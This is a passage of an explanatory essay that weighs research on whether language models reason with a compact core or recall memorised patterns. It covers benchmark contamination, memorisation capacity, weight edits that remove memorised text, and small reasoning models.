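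This test can't separate the two views very well, because a model that only filled in stored templates would also pass it. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the question is more revealing. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

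On questions like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63%, and the accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell to 77%. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, got only 18% right. Several models hardly improved when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant sentence. Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models had learned to turn every statement into an operation because the problems they trained on contained only useful information. A pupil who expects every number in a school problem to matter might make the same mistake, but should be less likely to make it after seeing the same problem solved eight times.

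These models are now two or three years old. Even in 2024, o1-preview did much better than most others on longer problems, getting 94% right when each question had two extra conditions, compared with 88% for GPT-4o and 42% for Gemma 2 9B. The old scores are therefore poor evidence of what current models lack. A high score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because the templates have been public for years and developers could have trained on them.

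### Memorisation inside written reasoning

A model may reason correctly for several steps and then write a wrong number because that number often follows the preceding words in its training text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for such errors in OLMo 2 13B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3 whose training text is also public.

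At each position in the model's written reasoning, they took the 20 most likely tokens and compared the model's ranking of them with their frequency in the corpus:

local memorisation score = ρ( P(xᵢ), f(w xᵢ) ), for i = 1 to 20

Here P(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token xᵢ, and f(w xᵢ) is how often that token follows w in the corpus, where w is the longest stretch of text just before the token that also appears in the corpus followed by that token. The rank correlation ρ is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Two similar scores replace w with words from the question or from further back in the answer.

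In one case, the model had to count how often a fruit appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, and the model's preferences at that point closely followed how often each number comes after "appearing" in ordinary text.

Li and colleagues also made rarer versions of school mathematics problems, with larger numbers, decimals or binary, and the model's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. Some of that drop must be due to harder arithmetic. Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than wrong ones on the ordinary problems, but lower scores on the rare versions. This suggests that the model used memorised phrases in both cases, and that they helped only when the problem was familiar.

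The paper reports that local memorisation led to up to 67% of wrong tokens. This figure is how often the local score was the highest of the three scores for a wrong token on ordinary school problems. Because one of the three must always be highest, the figure doesn't show that memorisation caused two thirds of the errors. A fairer measure is that the token with the highest score in a faulty step was a wrong one 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token chosen at random. That is a real association, but most errors must have other causes or ones the scores don't detect.

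### Tests whose answers are in the corpus

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for test questions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how much this can matter. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects, and for each bug the model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests.

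In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 of these tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One could only be solved with a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this setting. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In some cases, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task. Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only the task's identification number.

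Some of the errors lowered the models' scores. Of 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed, 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI recommended a newer set called SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. High scores and the last few failures on such tests are therefore weak evidence for or against the core view.

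### Puzzles designed to be new

Chollet's ARC tests are meant to avoid this problem by using puzzles that need very little knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

The third version consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover by trial and error what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to figures revised in April. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on games that ARC Prize hasn't published.

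That was with the Standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses to connect every company's models to the games. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already complained about that harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

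With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the first harness and 96.7% with the second. The model was the same, so its ability to learn a game depended heavily on what earlier information the harness kept available to it. Astra learned in context over a whole game rather than from a few examples, and this is some of the best evidence that a large model can learn something new without changes to its weights.

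ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Astra kept notes that a player who had only memorised old games would have no use for. It wrote them in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

Critics usually object that developers train models on similar puzzles. Developers can use ARC's public games and write thousands more in the same style, and outsiders can't check how much of this training Astra received. Gemini 3 had learned the colour code, which was already a sign of such training. It would also make the comparison with people less fair, because the test counts only the moves made during the game, not earlier training.

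I expect practice explains part of the rise, but it can't have taught Astra the rules of games it had never seen. It could have taught Astra a good way to explore this kind of game. That would be a real learning procedure, but perhaps a narrow one, like TabPFN's procedure for tables. We can't judge from ARC-AGI-3 how far it extends, because all the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major advance but doesn't claim that it shows general intelligence.

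### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematical problems are a better safeguard against recall, because no corpus can contain an answer that doesn't exist yet. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 unsolved problems left by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty from the 652 that were still open. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

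Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Five models each had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems, disproving one statement with a counterexample in 15 hours and proving another in 16. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

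Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. These solutions don't count towards any model's score because they weren't produced under the test's conditions. All 17 solutions are more recent than the training data of every model Epoch had tested.

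A low score here isn't good evidence for the many-patterns view, since human mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems. Requiring proofs in Lean also makes the test harder. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the written proof was 18 pages, but a computer-checkable version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a known result from scratch.

The successes matter more because Byrnes expects systems that imitate people to stop at existing human knowledge, and these proofs went at least slightly beyond it. He could reply that developers also train such models by rewarding correct answers, which isn't imitation. Epoch also helped the models by giving them 476,000 mathematics papers, algebra software and Lean, so they could look up known methods and try out many ideas.

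### Old methods in new combinations

A model that solves a new problem can't have recalled the answer, but it may have recalled every method it used. Suppose a model has the 10,000 separate procedures imagined earlier, and a problem needs five of them in the right order. There are 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, possible sequences, which is about 18 million times the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining text, so nearly all of the sequences must be missing from that text. A model that can combine its procedures will therefore solve many new problems, even if the procedures have little in common.

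The model still needs a way to choose the sequence of steps, because nobody could try all 10²⁰ of them. It could use a general procedure, like the loop that runs Python programs, or it could have learned separately for each field which step tends to work next. Mistakes then matter much less with a proof checker, because the model can discard a bad sequence and try another. Both explanations fit Astra's two proofs.

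High scores don't show that the procedure is compact either, because a large model and a small one get the same score if they solve the same problems.

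## What remains when memorised content is removed from a model

A more direct test of whether reasoning is separate from stored knowledge is to remove some of that knowledge from a model and see what it can still do. Karpathy suspects that such a model would reason better, while Goedecke worries that it would reason worse, because its reasoning may depend on the memorised examples. Several groups have tried this or something close to it on small models. What they could remove depends on how much a model memorises.

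### How much a model can memorise

The best-known estimate of how much a language model can memorise, about 3.6 bits per parameter, comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025). *How much do language models memorize?* measures memorisation by how much a model shortens the description of a passage, after subtracting whatever a model could predict from general patterns alone. For example, a model that can multiply shortens the description of a page of multiplications even if it hasn't memorised the page.

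To measure capacity, they used data without any patterns. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, and a program picked every token at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token therefore takes 11 bits and a sequence 704. For N sequences,

bits memorised = 704 × N − (total bits needed to encode the sequences with the model's help)

In one study, transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters memorised more bits as their training sets grew, until they reached a ceiling. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the ceiling was about 25 million bits, or 36,000 complete sequences. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision wasn't used for memorisation.

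The figure depends on the experimental set-up. Morris and colleagues call it a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to store the data, and they cite an earlier estimate of around 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reported only 0.78 for small transformers that memorised random labels.

Even the high figure rules out wholesale storage. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with its 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is

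70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits

252 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.017 bits per token

Patel's figure of 0.07 for the same model counted all 16 bits of every parameter. People predicting text need about 0.7 bits per character, or roughly 2.8 bits per token. If Llama 3 predicted that well and used its whole capacity to store text verbatim, it could hold about 90 billion tokens, or 0.6% of its corpus. This estimate extrapolates from models 3,500 times smaller, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 100 to change the conclusion.

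Still, 90 billion tokens is equivalent to 900,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each, so there is plenty of room for selected texts. According to Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from its opening chapter heading. At 2.8 bits per token, a 100,000-token novel would take up about 35 kilobytes. That is worth storing if the corpus contains many copies of the book or long quotations from it.

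An ordinary passage that appears only once is different, because a model memorises less of it when the training text exceeds the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues found this by training models on web text without duplicates. The models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and with more text than that, they got better at predicting new text. One explanation, much like Gwern's argument, is that a model that has run out of space has to use the same parameters for many passages. With enough text, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. From a formula fitted to these experiments, Morris and colleagues predict that once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter (Llama 3 trained on over 200), nobody will be able to tell from its loss on an average passage whether the passage was in the corpus.

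By the same estimate, Karpathy's cognitive core, with a billion parameters, could store only about 450 megabytes. The 10,000 imaginary procedures together need a gigabyte, so fewer than half would fit unless they shared parts.

### Finding the weights that few passages need

To remove memorised text, researchers have to find it among billions of parameters. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, do this by measuring how sensitive a trained model's loss is to small changes in its weights. A "direction" here means a particular combination of changes to many weights at once. If a trained model's weights move a small distance ε in some direction, its loss rises by roughly

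½ × κ × ε²

where κ is the curvature in that direction. High curvature means that even a small change does a lot of damage.

Earlier research had found that curvature is high for memorised examples, because a slight change to the right weights destroys an exact memory. Merullo and colleagues point out that the directions in weight space used for memorisation have low curvature when the loss is averaged over many examples. Suppose one passage in a million depends on a certain direction, and that passage's own loss has a curvature of 10,000 there. The average curvature is then 0.01. Another direction might help with grammar in half of all passages, with a curvature of 2 in each, for an average of 1. The first direction's curvature is 5,000 times higher for the passage that depends on it, but 100 times lower on average.

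Nobody can compute the full curvature of a large model, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. It treats each matrix of weights, W, as a sum of components that each recognise one pattern in the input and produce one pattern in the output:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and recorded what went into each matrix and how the loss responded to what came out.
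2. From these records they calculated a set of input patterns v_j, each with a number μ_j for how strongly it typically occurs, and a set of output patterns u_i, each with a number λ_i for how strongly the loss responds to it.
3. The component that connects v_j to u_i has a strength of u_iᵀ W v_j and an approximate curvature of λ_i × μ_j.
4. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and set the strength of all the others to zero.

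The researchers mainly used OLMo 2 7B and edited only the feed-forward blocks in three of its 32 layers. The procedure doesn't need a list of texts to forget, but they used some known memorised passages to decide which layers to edit and how much to remove.

The K-FAC edit cut the share of memorised training passages that the model could continue word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a separate set of historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An existing method that learns to suppress particular passages did about as well on the training passages (6.0%), but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. A cruder edit, which ignored curvature and removed the weakest components of the matrices, did slightly better than K-FAC on the training passages (3.0%) and slightly worse on the quotations (17.5%). On a 1-billion-parameter model, K-FAC was clearly better on the quotations.

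### What the edit damages

Merullo and colleagues then tested what else the edited model could do. Logical reasoning tasks kept 95–106% of their original accuracy, and questions that came with a source text kept 93–99%. Factual questions without a source kept 74–86%, mathematics 66–74% and memorised text 3–16%. These are some of the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | What it mainly requires | Before | After |
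|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| TriviaQA | Facts from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA with a relevant Wikipedia page | Reading | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning and arithmetic | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (average of 27 tasks) | Mostly reasoning | 49.9% | 47.5% |
| Boolean expressions (one of the 27) | Logic | 76.4% | 81.2% |

The drop in mathematics seems to come largely from calculation errors. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model's explanation matched the original's word for word up to 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

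That doesn't mean the model had memorised its sums, because the edit removes any component that few passages use, which could include a precise addition circuit like the one Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such a circuit from a collection of narrow rules of thumb.

Logical reasoning mostly survived, but the claim that it sometimes improved is weaker. Scores fell on 18 of the 27 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, stayed the same on four and rose on five. Two of those five involve tracking three or seven objects as people swap them. The original model scored 34.8% and 15.2% on these, about what guessing would give, so it had almost no ability to improve or lose. The largest gain was on Boolean expressions, which the paper illustrates with "False or not (True) and False". Both versions of the model wrongly work out that "False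 or not (True)" is true. The edited model gets the right final answer only because it then copies the word "and" correctly, while the original changes it to "or".

Counting objects and multi-step arithmetic account for most of the average drop. Scores on the other 25 tasks fell by only about one point on average, even though the edit removed nearly all the verbatim recall. This is evidence against the strongest form of Goedecke's worry, that reasoning depends on the memorised examples themselves. The TriviaQA scores also suggest that looking facts up can replace much of what the edit removed, as Karpathy hopes, though finding an answer on a page takes little reasoning. The edit also made the model worse at predicting other text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8, or about 0.26 bits per token.

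However, the edit separated what many passages use from what few passages use, and the results don't show that this also separated reasoning from knowledge. The edited model could still name the largest city in most countries, a kind of fact that comes up often, but its accuracy at naming the heads of companies fell by 78%. The edit would presumably have damaged a rarely used way of reasoning too. The many-patterns view predicts much the same result, because a hundred separate but common procedures would all have high average curvature. Merullo and colleagues describe a spectrum from memorisation to reasoning with no clean break, as one would expect if the edit mainly sorts abilities by how widely the model uses the weights behind them.

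Removing the memorised content did not make the model smaller, because each edited matrix has as many entries as before. Merullo and colleagues also warn that memorised text may come back after further training.

### When the memories are false

The same edit did improve an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained a network of 86 million parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after giving 10% of the training pictures random labels. The network could reproduce those labels only by memorising them. The edit reduced its recall of the false labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled pictures, up from 10.5%, although the training data did not include the true labels for those pictures. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

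This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that a network can memorise a wrong answer and still keep a general method that works. But a network trained without any false labels reached 77.2%, so the edit reversed less than half of the damage the labels had done. Forgetting could only help this network, because everything the researchers had made it memorise was wrong. Most of what a language model memorises is true, or at least helps it predict text. That is probably why Karpathy's prediction that a model would improve with less memory held for the pictures but not for language.

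### A direction for reasoning and recall

Another approach leaves the weights alone and looks at a model's internal activity while it reads a question. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model questions that need reasoning and questions that need recall, and recorded its activity, a long list of numbers, at the last token of each question. Then they subtracted the averages:

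**r** = (average activity for reasoning questions) − (average activity for recall questions)

The two kinds of question fell on opposite sides along this direction, in English and Chinese and in subjects from physics to history. Programming tasks, which need both, fell in between. GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question required correlated at 0.84 with the question's position along **r** in Llama 3 8B.

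Hong and colleagues then added a multiple of **r** to the models' activity as they answered, pushing them towards reasoning on the reasoning tests and towards recall on the others. They chose the strength of the push using separate questions. Llama 3 8B rose from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K, and Gemma 2 9B rose from 29.2% to 44.7% on a set of harder reasoning questions and from 37.5% to 50.1% on a set of recall questions. But in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and test, the gain was less than three points, and Mistral 7B stayed at 12.0% on school mathematics in several languages. Pushing the models away from reasoning lowered their scores more on the altered problems of GSM-Symbolic than on the originals, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals.

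The gains show that a model doesn't always make the best use of its abilities. They don't come from forgetting, since the push removes nothing from the weights, and someone has to decide which way to push for each kind of question. A direction that separates the two kinds of question could act as a switch between two mechanisms, or it could just reflect the subject and wording of the question.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, checked for this with 400 questions and a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. A single direction separated reasoning questions from factual ones with 99.75% accuracy. But a simple program using only the words in each question reached 96%, so most of the distinction can be detected from the words alone. Nabi then compared the model with a version that another developer had trained further by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. The two kinds of question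 were still almost perfectly separable, but the separating direction had turned by about 63 degrees on average (a cosine of 0.45, where 1 would mean no change).

A general reasoning mechanism could survive such a rotation if the model's whole internal representation changed with it, and Nabi didn't test whether the mechanism itself had changed. But researchers can't assume that a direction they found in one version of a model still corresponds to reasoning in the next. At least one method keeps such a direction fixed throughout further training.

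### Forgetting fifteen facts

In *Digital Metabolism*, Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) make the boldest claim, that forgetting facts can leave a "pure neural logic core". They made a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 forget which countries 15 cities are in.

Peng and colleagues attach a small classifier to one of the model's later layers. The classifier learns to read the country from the model's internal activity, while the model is trained to make the classifier fail. Training also penalises the model for naming the right country from memory, rewards it for doing so when the prompt contains the answer, and keeps its other output close to the original's. Afterwards the model never named the right country from memory, but always did when the prompt supplied it. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, the rate expected from guessing among 15 countries. Peng and colleagues acknowledge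 that the facts may still be in the model in a form that this classifier can't read.

So the method can suppress chosen facts while leaving the ability to use a supplied answer. The evidence about reasoning is much more limited, consisting of the model's answers to two GSM8K problems, about selling hair clips and babysitting, with no score on the whole test. The edited model organised its working under headings such as "Step 1", while the original wrote ordinary sentences but still solved both problems correctly. Peng and colleagues suggest that forgetting had freed capacity for logic, but say the new layout might be a side effect of the training and that they haven't shown what caused it.

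Forgetting the 15 facts would free only about one part in 16 million of the model's capacity, which can't plausibly have changed how it does arithmetic. Choosing one country out of about 200 takes 7.6 bits, so the 15 facts take up roughly 115 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 1.8 billion bits. A fair test of the idea would have to remove millions of facts and then measure reasoning on full benchmarks, or start with a model that keeps its facts in a separate memory.

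## How small a capable reasoning model can be

Removing knowledge from a finished model damages other things too, so some researchers have tried to build compact models from the start. One approach is to store rare facts separately during training.

### Facts in a separate memory

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2026), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated that split twice. Each group can have its own block of parameters. For each question, a program finds the groups that fit it best and adds their blocks to a small model called the anchor. The anchor trains on every document, but a block trains only on documents from its own group, so text about cooking can't overwrite what another block has stored about chemistry.

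The smallest anchor model has 160 million parameters and draws on 18 million more at a time from a memory bank of 4.6 billion. With this memory, its average score on seven tests of specific knowledge rose from 34.1% to 40.3%, nearly matching the 40.9% scored by an ordinary model with 410 million parameters. Most of the gain came from choosing the right blocks of memory, since a general-purpose block of the same size raised the score to only 35.7%. The memory made up for missing facts much better than for whatever else the larger model had learned. On six tests that depend more on reading and common sense, the small model with its memory scored 48.7%, compared with 52.3% for the larger one.

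The memory worked best for rare facts. An anchor model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct atomic numbers for only 17% of the least-mentioned chemical elements, and adding the memory raised this to 83%.

The results also gave some support to Karpathy's suspicion that stored facts get in the way. A 410-million-parameter anchor trained alongside a memory bank scored 55.5% on the second group of tests, even when it used only the general-purpose block. An ordinary model trained on the same amount of text scored 53.2%. The block added 50 million parameters, which may explain part of the difference. Pouransari and colleagues didn't test mathematics or programming, and left improving the anchor's reasoning to later work.

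### A billion parameters and little text

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) concentrated on reasoning in *HRM-Text*. They trained a model with a billion parameters, the size Karpathy guessed for his core, in 46 hours for about $1,500. They trained it on 40 billion unique tokens, repeating some for a total of 60 billion.

HRM-Text differs from an ordinary language model in two main ways. First, for each token, it runs a fast module three times and a slow module once, then repeats the cycle. This takes about four times as much computation as running each layer once. Second, it trains only on questions with answers and learns to predict only the answers, while ordinary pretraining also trains a model to predict the questions.

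| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (harder problems) | MMLU (exams in many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 60 billion | 84.5% | 56.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 36 trillion | 53.0% | 34.2% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 9 trillion | 77.7% | 48.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 38.4% | 24.2% | 59.6% |
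| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 75.5% | 40.0% | 65.8% |

HRM-Text does best at mathematics but less well on MMLU, which requires more knowledge. Wang and colleagues think this points towards systems with "a compact reasoning core" and a separate store of facts.

The paper's comparisons suggest that most of the gain over ordinary text prediction came from the way the model was trained. An ordinary transformer of the same size, with the same data and computing power, scored 48.4% on GSM8K when it had to predict all of the text. It scored 75.1%, about the same as Olmo 3, when it had to predict only the answers and could read each question as a whole. The new architecture added the last nine points.

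The result also depends heavily on the training data, which include large collections of mathematics exercises. Other language models wrote many of the answers, and some came from reasoning models, with the long working removed. The $1,500 doesn't include the cost of building and running those models. This use of large models is quite close to Karpathy's plan to have them prepare the text for a small one, and the result is encouraging for that plan. But a model that has practised so many exercises may be good at exercises rather than at reasoning in general. Wang and colleagues found little sign that the test questions had leaked into the training data, except on a reading test, but their eight tests don't show whether the model can learn an unfamiliar task.

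### Very small networks for puzzles

Some networks that solve difficult puzzles are over a hundred times smaller than HRM-Text. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only two layers and at most 7 million parameters. It keeps the puzzle, its current answer and a list of numbers that serves as scratch paper. To solve a Sudoku, it does the following:

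1. It updates the scratch paper six times, looking at the puzzle and its current answer each time.
2. It uses the scratch paper to revise the answer.
3. It does both steps three times, which makes up one round, and continues for 16 rounds.

The same two layers therefore run 336 times. After training on 1,000 difficult Sudokus, a version with 5 million parameters solved 87.4% of 423,000 new ones. A version with four layers, which had twice as many parameters and did slightly more computation per round, solved only 79.5%. With so few examples, a larger network may be more prone to memorising them.

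The 7-million-parameter version scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, two sets of Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. Many large language models did worse in 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues gave the work their top paper award that year. Large models have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

The Tiny Recursive Model is a method for building narrow solvers. A network trained on Sudoku can't solve a maze or answer a question in English. Even within ARC, it is less general than its score suggests. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the network looks up a learned code for each puzzle by the puzzle's identification number. A new puzzle has no code until the network has trained on that puzzle's examples. The 7 million parameters don't include these codes. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports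 that training took over 48 hours on four high-end chips.

CompressARC, from *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It starts from scratch on each puzzle and trains only on that one, without the final answer, to find the shortest description of the puzzle. If every output grid is a mirror image of its input, for example, writing down the inputs and the mirror rule takes fewer bits than writing down all the grids, and the rule then supplies the missing output. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

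CompressARC uses the two-part code to solve puzzles. It used no text corpus, so any general method it has must come from the program that Liao and Gu wrote. That supports the learner view more than the core view, though only for small coloured grids.

### Training thirteen numbers

Another line of research starts with a full-sized model and studies how little has to change for it to reason well. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward depends on whether the final answer is right, which a program can check. Developers often adjust every parameter or use LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports that even the smallest ordinary LoRA for Qwen2.5-7B trains about 2.5 million parameters.

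Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained far fewer. They replaced each weight matrix W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and represent its strongest patterns. The P's are small random matrices that never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many weight matrices share. This is a bit like giving the network a few sliders that each shift many layers at once in a fixed, arbitrary way.

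With 13 of these numbers, or 26 bytes, the model's score on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. With 120 it reached 95%. Training on written solutions instead of rewards reached only 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution contains many irrelevant details, such as its wording, that training pushes the model to store. A reward gives at most one bit per attempt, but that bit shows whether the answer was right.

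The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates how much the model learned. In a second set of experiments, the same model started at 88.2%, and adjusting 13 numbers raised its score to only 91.8%. Much of the first gain may have come from something like giving answers in the expected form. The improvement on harder problems is more convincing. Adjusting 13 numbers raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Adjusting 196 raised it to 53.2%, and adjusting all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%.

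The number of training examples can also be tiny. Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yiping Wang and colleagues in which reinforcement learning worked, under certain settings, with a single training problem.

### Why a small switch can control a large mechanism

Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each make 208 bits, less than half the length of the one-line program that prints the addition table. That is too little space for the training to have added a general method of reasoning, so nearly everything the model needed must already have been in its weights. This supports the claim that models have useful procedures before this final training.

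This result doesn't show that those procedures are compact. Like the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found, the 208 bits work only with the rest of the model. The bits could, for example, make the model write longer and more careful answers, which would help whether it had one general procedure or 10,000 special ones. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change.

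Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best scores. This suggests that larger models already have more ability for training to switch on, and that the number of trained parameters probably doesn't measure the size of the reasoning mechanism. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, perhaps because they had seen similar problems in pretraining. All of this evidence comes from mathematics.

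Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only selects what a model could already do. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts and training raises this to 80%. The trained model is far more likely to succeed in a single attempt, but given 200 attempts, the original has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of solving the problem at least once. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that when both had many attempts, the original models could solve more problems than the trained ones. Others replied that longer training on a wider range of tasks produced solutions that the original models never found.

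The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because training that only makes a model more reliably choose the steps it already preferred can let it prove things that were out of reach in practice. If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete about one attempt in 38,000. At 99% per step, it will complete more than a third.

### What extra size still provides

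The companies with the best models mostly don't publish the models' sizes, so outsiders can't accurately plot how performance changes with size from small models to the frontier. Comparisons within one family are more informative. After full reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 87.0% on GSM8K and the 7-billion version 91.7%. On 500 problems from the harder MATH test, the scores were 69.0% and 78.2%. The gap was wider on the harder problems, which is a reason not to judge small models by school mathematics alone. The smaller Qwen model, which is from 2024, also does slightly better on GSM8K than HRM-Text.

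Pouransari and colleagues compared their ordinary models with and without help from outside. One kind of help was a passage retrieved from Wikipedia, which is a simple form of search, and the other was their memory bank:

| Model size | Reading and common sense, no help | Specific knowledge, no help | Specific knowledge, with Wikipedia | Specific knowledge, with memory bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
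| 160 million | 43.6% | 32.8% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| 410 million | 48.6% | 38.5% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| 1.4 billion | 56.0% | 46.9% | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Access to Wikipedia closed only about a third of the gap in specific knowledge between the 410-million-parameter model and the 1.4-billion one, and it slightly lowered scores for reading and common sense. This is a fairly weak test of Karpathy's idea, because none of these models had learned to search or work with documents, and a small model with good post-training should use them better. Still, access to an encyclopedia doesn't automatically make a small model perform like a larger one.

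Many good small models also get part of their ability from larger ones. *Tina* (2025), for example, presents small reasoning models trained cheaply with LoRA, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already distilled from its much larger R1. Such a model shows how few parameters can support an ability, but not how many a network needs to learn it from ordinary text.

### Learning a procedure can take more room than storing it

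The difference between running and discovering is the subject of a June 2026 paper that Goodfire lists among its fundamental research. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, begin with the usual formula for how a model's loss falls:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. More data can shrink the last term to almost nothing, but it doesn't change the middle one. The measured value of α is about 0.46, so a model a tenth the size has a middle term 10^0.46, or about 2.9, times as large. When developers divide their computing power well between size and data, the last two terms are about equal, so they add up to about twice the middle term. A model half the size could therefore match the larger model's loss by training on much more data, since its middle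 term is only 1.4 times as large. A model a tenth the size could not, however much data it had. Huang and colleagues warn that the formula may not hold for unlimited data.

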